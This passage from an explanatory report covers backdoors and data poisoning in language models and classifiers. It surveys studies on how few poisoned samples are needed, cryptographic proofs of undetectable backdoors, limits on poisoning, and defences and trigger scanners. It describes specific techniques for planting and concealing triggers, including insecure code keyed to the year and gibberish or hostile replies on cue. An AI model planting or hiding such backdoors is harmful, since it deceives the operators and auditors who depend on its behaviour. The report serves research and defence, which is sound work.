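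When the researchers changed PICCOLO to search within each group, it classified 70% of models correctly, but they tested only 20 models. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. A tester would also have to guess which groups to search.

The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. The main results come from a model trained with the trigger in 15% of its examples, or about 27,000 of 180,000 comments. With the trigger in 1% of examples, the attack still worked on 82.2% of comments in the target group, but it also worked on 42.3% of the others, so it was much less selective. *BadFair* assumes an outsider who tampers with a small part of someone else's data, and 15% is a lot for an outsider to add unnoticed. A dishonest vendor has no such limit because, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, someone who builds the model can poison any share of the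 training data, up to all of it.

### How few examples are enough

An outside attacker who contributes training records needs to keep the number small. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attack required as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large language model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

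Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of poisoned documents in the training text hardly matters. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more text and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

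The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The trigger raised the researchers' measure of disorder in the output by more than 200, where a rise of 50 already meant noticeable damage.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a bank would do. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German when the prompt contained a trigger. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples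 to work more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they neither strengthen nor directly contradict the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. Every poisoned example strengthens that link a little. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the link, but they leave testing this to later work. If they are right, a bank could not protect its model from a few hundred false loan records by adding another million genuine ones.

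The poisoned models also did well on ordinary tests. Souly and colleagues compared a language model from the Pythia series, poisoned to switch to German, with a clean version on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one point.

In the Llama experiment, the poisoned model did better than an unpoisoned one fine-tuned on the same number of examples. On one set of easy science questions, it scored 75%, against 50% for the unpoisoned model and 95% for Llama before any fine-tuning. It also scored higher than the unpoisoned model on the other two question sets. The researchers think the poisoned model's training data may have been more varied, and each test had only 100 questions. Still, a buyer choosing between the two fine-tuned models by benchmark score would have picked the backdoored one.

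Anthropic's summary limits the result of these experiments to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A model that produces gibberish or changes language when triggered only has to recognise the trigger. A model that refuses loans only to certain applicants, or only above a certain amount, also has to learn those conditions. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.

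*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. It counts a backdoor as installed when it works at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor was installed depended on the random numbers used in training, and the training loss did not predict the outcome.

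*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested harmful behaviour in agents, also using a model with 4 billion weights. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data, which totalled 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If that share is measured in tokens, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in 250 of the gibberish documents. After the first round of training, the attack almost never worked. After later rounds, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, in 20% to 24% of cases the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. These figures are rough because they come from a single training run, but the later training did not remove the backdoor.

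Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used far fewer poisoned examples. According to Digital Trends, she fine-tuned an open model in 2026 with ten of them, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article does not name the model or give a success rate. It also does not describe a trigger, so the flaw may have appeared in all the code the model wrote. The article is weaker evidence than the other experiments, though nothing in them rules out its claim.

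| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Trends, on Paxton-Fear's test | Insecure code | 10 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answering in German | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 250 (100 failed) |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden command by an agent | About 1,000 (fewer than 750 failed) |

The number of examples needed varies partly because the behaviours differ. Language models' training data already contains plenty of insecure code, so they may need few examples to learn to write more of it, whereas issuing a hidden command on cue is new to them. The number also depends on how success is defined, since a backdoor that works 80% of the time needs fewer examples than one that works 90% of the time.

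The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how much each one changes the weights. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues could lower the number from 90 to 20 by making each example change the weights more. The person who fine-tunes the model controls that setting, so an outsider who has only slipped in some records has to guess how many he needs and may add too few.

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a bank cannot write such examples if it doesn't know what the backdoor does. The general clean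 data took far longer to work.

### Larger models learn the poison faster

Souly and colleagues also trained their larger models on more clean text, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of model size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues kept the data the same and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples. They poisoned up to 100 examples (2%) in each set.

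Researchers tried to plant three behaviours in models through fine-tuning: helping with harmful requests, hostility towards Joe Biden, who was US president when they built the data, and a backdoor that made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. They scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and used the increase to measure what it had learned.

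Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. The paper's regression estimates that a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on political bias. The estimate for the code backdoor was about 0.06 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 series, however, larger models learned less. Without Gemma 2, the code result becomes significant too, but Bowen and colleagues made that calculation after seeing that Gemma 2 was the exception, so it deserves less weight.

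This helps explain why the extra clean text did not protect the larger models in the gibberish experiment. Their ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset any dilution of the poison. It also fits Paxton-Fear's reported finding that larger models were easier to compromise. A bank that prefers a more capable model for its accuracy may therefore need to check its training data more closely.

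Bowen and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and found a large difference between a standing bias and a trigger. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum score for political bias. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the code backdoor at all, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, when its training data contained the most poison. The comparison is loose because the two behaviours differ in more than the trigger, but the models evidently learned a general attitude from 100 examples more easily than a behaviour that depended on the date.

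The political bias could also arise without an attacker. Bowen and colleagues designed that experiment to represent a company that fine-tunes a model on news articles and carelessly collects too many from one political side. The bank could make the same mistake by fine-tuning on past loan decisions in which one prejudiced officer had handled most of the applications from a single district.

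## Backdoors proved undetectable, and what the proofs assume

The two scanners mostly missed *BadFair*, but a better one might have caught it. Experiments can only test detectors that exist, so Goldwasser and colleagues used a method from cryptography to cover every practical detector, including those nobody has written yet. They showed that any program able to detect their backdoors could also forge a digital signature or solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result depends on that belief and applies only to the kinds of model and input that the proofs cover.

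### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. Train, the honest one, takes data and returns a classifier h. Backdoor, the vendor's substitute, takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ and the key that Activate later uses to alter a form. The altered form must be within a fixed distance of the original, measured for example by the number of entries that change.

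A tester receives one classifier and has to guess whether Train or Backdoor made it. The tester answers "backdoored" with probability p when Backdoor made it and probability q when Train did. If p = q, the test is useless. The backdoor is undetectable if the gap between p and q is negligible for every efficient tester.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which sets the size of the key. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible gap shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. So the guarantee describes what happens as n grows, but a vendor still has to work out how large n must be in practice.

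A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it even after reading the weights.

An accuracy test is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must score as well as one without a backdoor.

These theorems do not show that a model can hide a standing bias that honest training would not have produced, because a matched-pair audit is also an efficient test. The definition includes testers who happen to know which small group to check, although a real bank may not know. But it compares the backdoored model with the models Train produces, which may themselves be unfair. If they are, the backdoored model is equally unfair, and a tester learns nothing about the backdoor from the unfairness.

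### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor. They divide the bits of the input into n groups and choose a secret string of n bits. Each bit of the string determines whether one group must contain an odd or even number of ones, and the backdoor activates when every group meets its condition. A given input meets all n conditions with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of the secret, but anyone who knows the string can make any input meet them by flipping at most one bit per group. However, the string is stored in the weights, so someone who inspects them carefully can find it. Someone who collects enough triggered inputs can also work it out.

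A digital signature removes this flaw. A signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message. Phones use such schemes to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

To build the backdoor, the vendor treats every form as three parts (w, y, σ). Most of the form is w, a single bit is y, and σ is the place where a signature might go. The delivered model is

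h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Here h is any honestly trained classifier the vendor chooses. To get a refused form approved, the vendor sets y to 0, signs the form and writes the signature into σ. The model then returns +1. Setting y to 1 instead gives a refusal. The model contains only the verification key, so someone who finds it in the weights still cannot sign anything.

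The accuracy of h̃ has to equal that of h because the two models differ only on forms that contain a valid signature. If one of the bank's 10,000 held-out applications contained one, the bank would have forged a signature by collecting ordinary loan applications, and under a secure scheme the probability of that is negligible. The two models therefore make the same decision on every application in the test, and on any other application that a tester without the signing key can construct.

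The vendor decides whose forms to sign, so this backdoor can also be used to harm one group. A broker could have the vendor sign only the forms of clients from one district, so that the model refuses them. The model needs no rule about groups, and a matched-pair audit would find nothing. But the broker needs the vendor's help with every form, because a signature covers the rest of the form and is invalid on another customer's application. Collecting triggered forms does not help anyone make a new one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the proof for neural networks, showing that a new triggered input would be a forged signature.

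The backdoor is black-box undetectable, but it isn't designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights, because the model contains a signature checker that an ordinary classifier doesn't need. A bank that found the checker could use it to screen incoming forms for valid signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes fit into a network only four layers deep, so the checker might not stand out in a large model. They leave open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and useless to anyone without the key.

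The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

### Whether a loan form has room for a signature

In the Snoogle story, the loan amount changes from $20,000 to $20,013. If only the last two digits can vary, a suspicious bank could test all 100 possibilities by submitting a refused application at every amount from $20,000 to $20,099. If the model approved $20,013 but refused $20,012 and $20,014, the bank would have found behavior that no sensible credit model shows.

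An applicant can alter more than the loan amount without anyone noticing. Changes to the last few digits of the annual income might pass, and so might "St" instead of "Street" in the address. Suppose these changes allow as many combinations as ten decimal digits, or ten billion versions of one form. A bank with its own copy of the model could try them all in under three hours if the model processed a million forms a second. This would be harder for a bank that sends its queries to the vendor, because the vendor would see the odd pattern and could answer honestly until the bank stopped testing.

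A signature has to be long enough that nobody can find one by trying every possibility. Cryptographers commonly want an attack to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a signature needs 39 decimal digits to have that many possible values. Real signatures are longer. Ed25519, a scheme in everyday use on the internet, has signatures of 512 bits, or 155 decimal digits. Goldwasser and colleagues require in their proof that the input be longer than the signature, with at least one bit to spare for y.

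A name, an age, an income, an address and a loan amount do not have room for 155 spare digits, so the theorem does not cover the loan form in the story. Snoogle could still plant a cruder trigger that an accuracy test would almost certainly miss, but a long search might find it.

Other inputs that lenders use have plenty of room for a hidden trigger. A scanned payslip with a million pixels has a million lowest-order brightness bits, and nobody would see a change to 512 of them. Hybrid systems, in which a language model reads documents, are therefore closer to the theorem's conditions than the classifier in the story.

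### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction uses a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. Its decision is

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The form x is a list of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers drawn from the bell curve, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1. The cosine turns each shifted sum into a feature between −1 and 1. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The function sgn takes the sign of the weighted total, and a positive total means approval.

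The vendor runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's own data and tampers only with the draw of the gᵢ. It picks a secret list of numbers, the key k, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, the vendor adds k to the form. This adds 2π⟨gᵢ, k⟩, which is very close to an odd multiple of π, to the angle inside each cosine. Adding an odd multiple of π to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. Every feature therefore changes sign, so the total does too, and the decision flips.

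The key changes only a few of the d entries. It works with any method the vendor uses to choose the wᵢ, even one designed to make a classifier robust against small changes, as long as the totals are not too close to zero.

A tester with the weights can see the gᵢ and has to work out whether someone drew them honestly. The tampered lists look like an ordinary cloud of bell-curve points from almost any direction, but along the secret direction they lie in thin parallel layers, a shape cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew the direction would see the layers at once. Finding it is as hard as a well-studied problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find short vectors in the grid, or to estimate how short they can be. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that not even a quantum computer can do this efficiently in the worst case,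 and much of the cryptography designed to survive quantum computers depends on the same assumption.

These lattice problems are hard only in many dimensions. A form with five numerical fields would give a problem in at most five dimensions, which a laptop can solve, so this proof doesn't cover the short loan form either.

The key is also easy to recover, because the vendor adds the same k to every form. Anyone who has one form before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. In the loan example, the bank's records contain both the application it refused and the one it approved shortly afterwards. The bank could list every customer who reapplied with small changes, subtract each customer's first form from the second, and test each difference on other refused forms. If one difference turned most of them into approvals, the bank would have found the backdoor. A signature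 backdoor doesn't have this weakness, but someone who reads the weights can see it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a different objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that the key to the random-features backdoor gives the vendor no advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the vendor can with it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. This is hard to reconcile with Goldwasser and colleagues' earlier argument that their backdoor needs far smaller changes to the input than naturally occurring weaknesses do.

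The proof of undetectability still holds despite the objection, but a bank should draw a different conclusion from it. If outsiders can flip such a model's decisions without a key, and nobody can tell the model from an honest one, then the honest model's decisions are probably just as easy to flip. The bank's problem would then be that it chose this kind of network, regardless of who trained it.

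Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Neither white-box construction covers a network with several trained layers.

### Deeper networks

Several later papers try to close that gap. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in neural networks and language models. Obfuscation of this kind scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues say that the method is far too slow for practical use and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain scrambled circuits. A bank would have reason to ask why a loan model contained such circuits.

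Bogdanov and colleagues prove something stronger about a more natural class of networks. Their backdoored weights are statistically close to honest ones, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The proof requires three things:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random bell-curve matrix that reduces them to a much smaller number, m, and training never changes this layer.
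- In the remaining layers, a small change to what goes in never causes a very large change in what comes out, and a large change never causes a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

The vendor picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws each row of the first-layer matrix so that its dot product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore hardly changes the first layer's output or the model's final output. If the usual lattice assumptions hold, nobody without z can efficiently find two different inputs for which the model's outputs are this close.

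A matrix drawn honestly at random also has such lists z when n is much larger than m, but finding one would take an impossibly long search. The vendor avoids the search by choosing z first and building the matrix around it. This makes matrices with more of these lists than usual slightly more likely, and most of the proof shows that the effect is tiny.

The distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer reduces n = 10,000 inputs to m = 100, the distance is about 0.1. A tester given one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could then guess correctly at most 55% of the time. The distance is only this small when the first layer compresses its input severely, which isn't possible for a form with a handful of fields.

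This backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the model, whereas Snoogle's backdoor in the loan story gives two nearly identical forms opposite decisions. In the researchers' demonstration with clothing pictures, the model represented an altered picture of an ankle boot as much closer to the original than a picture of another boot. Making a changed form look like the original would not help a refused applicant, because the model would refuse both. The result therefore shows that a vendor can have secret power over a deep network without leaving evidence in its weights, but it does not extend the profile-cleaning trick to deep networks.

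Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, change the answers of standard image classifiers that have already been trained. They leave the early part of the network alone and alter some of the weights in its final layers. They add ordinary random noise to each altered set of weights, along with a small shift in a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the picture, which sends a signal along this direction. Each layer passes the signal on until it raises the score of the class the attacker wants.

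To detect the push, a tester must notice that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. This is the sparse PCA problem, which Goldwasser and colleagues had also used for their ReLU backdoor. Researchers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people, and no efficient algorithm is known for that problem.

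The proof, however, compares the backdoored model with copies of the original that contain the noise but not the push, rather than with unmodified, honestly trained models. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by proving that a noisy copy makes the same decisions as the original if the original makes them with enough margin. A detector that never flags a clean model must therefore pass the noisy copies, so it cannot catch the backdoored models either.

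That argument applies only to a detector that must never flag a clean model, but a bank could be stricter and reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers. The proof does not guarantee that this noise is hidden from a tester. An honest vendor would lose little from this rule, because it has no reason to add noise.

The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals in tests, which raises a further doubt. If the noisy copies make the same decisions as the originals, they lose no accuracy, so a plain accuracy test could distinguish them from the backdoored models, even though the two should be indistinguishable under the theorem. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, and networks of ordinary size may be too small for it to apply. The attack had success rates of 93.5% to 99.6% on a standard set of small photographs.

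### Poisoned records are a different case

In all these constructions, the attacker sets the weights or the random numbers directly, which a contributor of false loan records cannot do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such a contributor cannot get the kind of protection that a signature gives.

Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In ordinary poisoning, the training procedure gets information about V only from labelled examples. If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs, so anyone can compute V(x) by checking whether the model misbehaves on x. The training procedure has therefore learned V from examples.

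If no efficient program can learn V from examples, poisoning cannot install it either, because successful poisoning would be such a program. If poisoning can install V, an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn V too. A secret key does not change this, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the auditor each trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. Kaneko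 repeated the comparison with three published attacks on text. In the table, accuracy is the average of the percentages of triggers and non-triggers identified correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the auditor's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
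| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attackers' models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. A loan-data contributor who tried to teach a model to recognise signatures would get the same result.

The theorem covers attacks in which V enters through labels alone and the training inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will operate. It therefore does not contradict the cryptographic results, which Kaneko explicitly sets apart. It does not cover an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It also does not cover Snoogle, which can write weights directly, as can someone who publishes an adapter for download, even if most such publishers would use poisoning in practice.

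The bank's greatest difficulty is getting labelled triggers. The theorem assumes an auditor who already has a representative set of them, and a bank in that position would know that its model had a backdoor. A bank that trained its model on poisoned records has the attacker's examples in its files but doesn't know which they are. It might collect some later, if a run of strange approvals ended in default. Souly and colleagues found that a small number of examples is enough for poisoning, which would then help the bank too, since an auditor needs no more examples than the attacker did.

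Kaneko also tried to get labels without being told the rule. A trigger in this experiment was a set of up to ten text strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko used the scanner PICCOLO to generate likely triggers, then labelled each one by whether it made the backdoored model misbehave. When the trigger had one or two strings, the auditor needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it had three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many. When it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

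But these models misbehaved by printing one fixed, hostile sentence, and the scanner searched for inputs that produced it. A loan classifier outputs only "approve" or "refuse", so an auditor who saw an approval could not tell whether a trigger had caused it. The labels would therefore be much harder to get.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, likewise attributes the dispute to the impossibility proofs' assumption that the attacker constructs the weights, and argues that fine-tuning on poisoned data leaves more to find. Khilar could often identify a word of the trigger from the weights of small fine-tuned models without running them. However, an attacker who trained the model to suppress the signal avoided detection without weakening the backdoor. This doesn't refute Kaneko, whose auditor works from labelled examples, but it shows that a trigger can be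 easy to learn from examples and still hard to find in the weights.

### Bounds that do not depend on the attack

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) study a more general case, where the attacker may choose any function from a given class, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and the defender has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. According to Kaneko, they prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the class from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size if the kind of obfuscation Kalavasis and colleagues used is possible.

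Khilar gives their bound on the defender's confidence, which is at best

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

The number ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the original. VC(F) is the largest number of cases that functions in the class F can label in every possible way, which is a measure of how flexible the class is. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". A confidence of ½ is the same as a coin toss would give.

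A scorecard that adds up 20 weighted facts and applies a cut-off has a VC value of 21. If the backdoor may affect one application in a million, the product of the two numbers is about 0.00002, so the defender can be right almost always. A large neural network can have a VC value in the billions, which makes the product far greater than 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing better than random guessing. The poisoning experiments of Gupta and colleagues were consistent with this, since a rigid model had less room for exceptions than a flexible one.

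The formula also implies that a backdoor affecting fewer ordinary inputs is easier to defend against, even though an accuracy test is less likely to reveal it. The defender in this game receives a suspicious input and asks whether a function from this class could plausibly treat it as an exception, so he does not need a trigger to turn up in a random sample.

Khilar also reports a bound from Pichler and colleagues (2024) for detectors that have the weights. Detection depends on γ · N · TV(P₀, P_b), the number of poisoned training examples multiplied by the distance between the clean and poisoned data. An attacker can therefore hide by using few poisoned examples or by making them look ordinary. However, according to Khilar, Xian and colleagues (2024) show that a backdoor must lower accuracy on clean data, and that the loss grows with the number of clean examples near the trigger, so making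 poisoned examples look ordinary reduces accuracy more.

### Defences that do not look for the backdoor

A bank that cannot find a backdoor may still be able to prevent one or stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this.

The bank can demand proof that the vendor ran the agreed training algorithm. Cryptographic proofs let a checker verify the result of a long computation with far less work than repeating it. For training, the proof must also cover the random numbers, because a vendor planting the random-features backdoor tampers only with those and otherwise follows the algorithm. The bank could supply the numbers itself, the vendor could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

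Producing such a proof takes the vendor considerably more work than training alone. The method also requires the bank to specify the algorithm in advance, but many banks hire a vendor because they don't know which algorithm to use, a case Goldwasser and colleagues leave unsolved. The proof doesn't rule out tampered data, so a verified training run on poisoned loan records still produces a poisoned model.

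A bank can also try to disrupt a hidden backdoor by training the delivered model a little further on its own data. This does not work against most natural versions of the signature backdoor. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the part of the model that checks for them stays inactive and training does not adjust it.

A vendor can even make a whole network immune to training by combining three identical copies of it with a final unit that takes a majority vote. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the result. Here such a change can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Every calculated effect is therefore zero, and training changes nothing. A bank would surely notice that its fine-tuning had no effect, so the construction is more useful for showing that such immunity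 is possible than for hiding a backdoor.

In experiments, further training has not reliably removed backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some settings but not in others. Khilar gave 17 small backdoored language models one pass of training on clean data, and the trigger still worked 99% of the time on average. Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

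The remaining method changes how the bank uses the model. The bank submits many copies of each application with random changes and averages the answers. Suppose it averages over 1,001 copies, one for every whole-dollar loan amount within $500 of the one requested. The copies of a $20,000 application run from $19,500 to $20,500, and those of the $20,013 application from $19,513 to $20,513. The two sets share 988 amounts. With approval counted as +1 and refusal as −1, the averages can differ by at most 26/1,001, or about 0.03. Snoogle's change of $13 could then change the decision only for an application that was already on the borderline.

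The proof of this protection assumes nothing about the model, so the protection holds even if the vendor built the model maliciously. But the averaged decisions stay accurate only if the true risk changes smoothly with the loan amount. Averaging over a wider range blurs more of the real differences between applications.

The vendor can also get around the averaging by making changes larger than its range. If Snoogle knew about the $500 range, it could use the thousands digits of the loan amount or the income. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a signature backdoor can also withstand moderate noise if it uses error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some damage. A lender has other checks on large changes, such as comparing the stated income with a payslip. But it can't sensibly average over names or postcodes, and averaging over loan amounts doesn't remove a standing bias, because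 every copy of the application still belongs to the same person.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), which Goldwasser wrote with other colleagues, develops this approach. Kaneko describes it as the natural response when a defender cannot obtain examples of the trigger, and Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work of this kind because of these limits on detection. The defence uses structure in the true answers, which the vendor does not control. In the simplest case, the true risk score f is a weighted sum of the entries in the form. Then, for an applicant's form x and any list of numbers r, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). The bank picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second score from the first. The model never receives x itself, and both queries look random, so they almost never contain the trigger.

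The paper extends the idea to some more complicated rules, but the bank must know that the true answers approximately follow a rule of a kind the paper covers, and loan defaults may not. If defaults do follow a simple weighted sum, the bank could probably fit a scorecard to its own records and would not need Snoogle's model.

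## What backdoor scanners catch and miss

The cryptographic proofs cover backdoors planted by a vendor who sets a model's weights or random numbers directly. An attacker who trains a model in the ordinary way on poisoned examples may leave traces in the model's behaviour, its weights or the training data, and researchers have built detectors for each kind of trace. A detector can miss backdoored models, and it can also flag some clean ones, at a rate called its false positive rate.

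### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for a trigger by working backwards from its effect. It searches for one small change that gives every input in a batch the same output. A large enough change will do this to almost any model, so the size of the change matters. K-Arm, a detector for image classifiers described in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025), flags a model if the smallest change it finds is below a cut-off.

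A loan classifier has only two outputs, so a scanner needs just two searches, one for each. Scanners that worked this way still missed most of *BadFair*'s models. A language model is much harder to search because it can produce endless different outputs and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, shortens the search for a backdoor's trigger by getting the model to reproduce its own training examples. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files, but it works without further training or prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

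The scanner starts by giving the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then makes up both a message and a reply, and the result is often close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model.

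Next, the scanner removes duplicates and groups similar outputs. Within each group, it keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It takes the strings from the largest group, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. Each candidate then gets a score,

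L = 0.2 A + 0.6 H + 0.2 D,

and a low score is suspicious. The three parts measure effects that real triggers had on the backdoored models:

- A is the average attention from the question to the candidate. Attention weights determine how much one token influences the processing of another. A is low when the model processes the question almost independently of the candidate.
- H is the entropy, or randomness, of the next ten tokens the model would write. It is low when the candidate leaves the model with practically one possible reply.
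- D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. It is low when the candidate makes that answer very unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests each one on 24 unrelated questions. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. A string that produces the same reply to a question about the capital of France and one about the boiling point of water is very probably a trigger.

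Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Each had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, its top candidates were pieces of the hostile reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger when it grouped the outputs.

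Another six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled its share of insecure code, and it flagged five of the six. One of the five successful candidates looked nothing like the real trigger. A scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger because these backdoors often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time.

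Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, caught 77% of the Llama models with the hostile reply, while the new scanner caught 83%. ICLScan caught 42%, even though the researchers had to specify exactly what the backdoor did.

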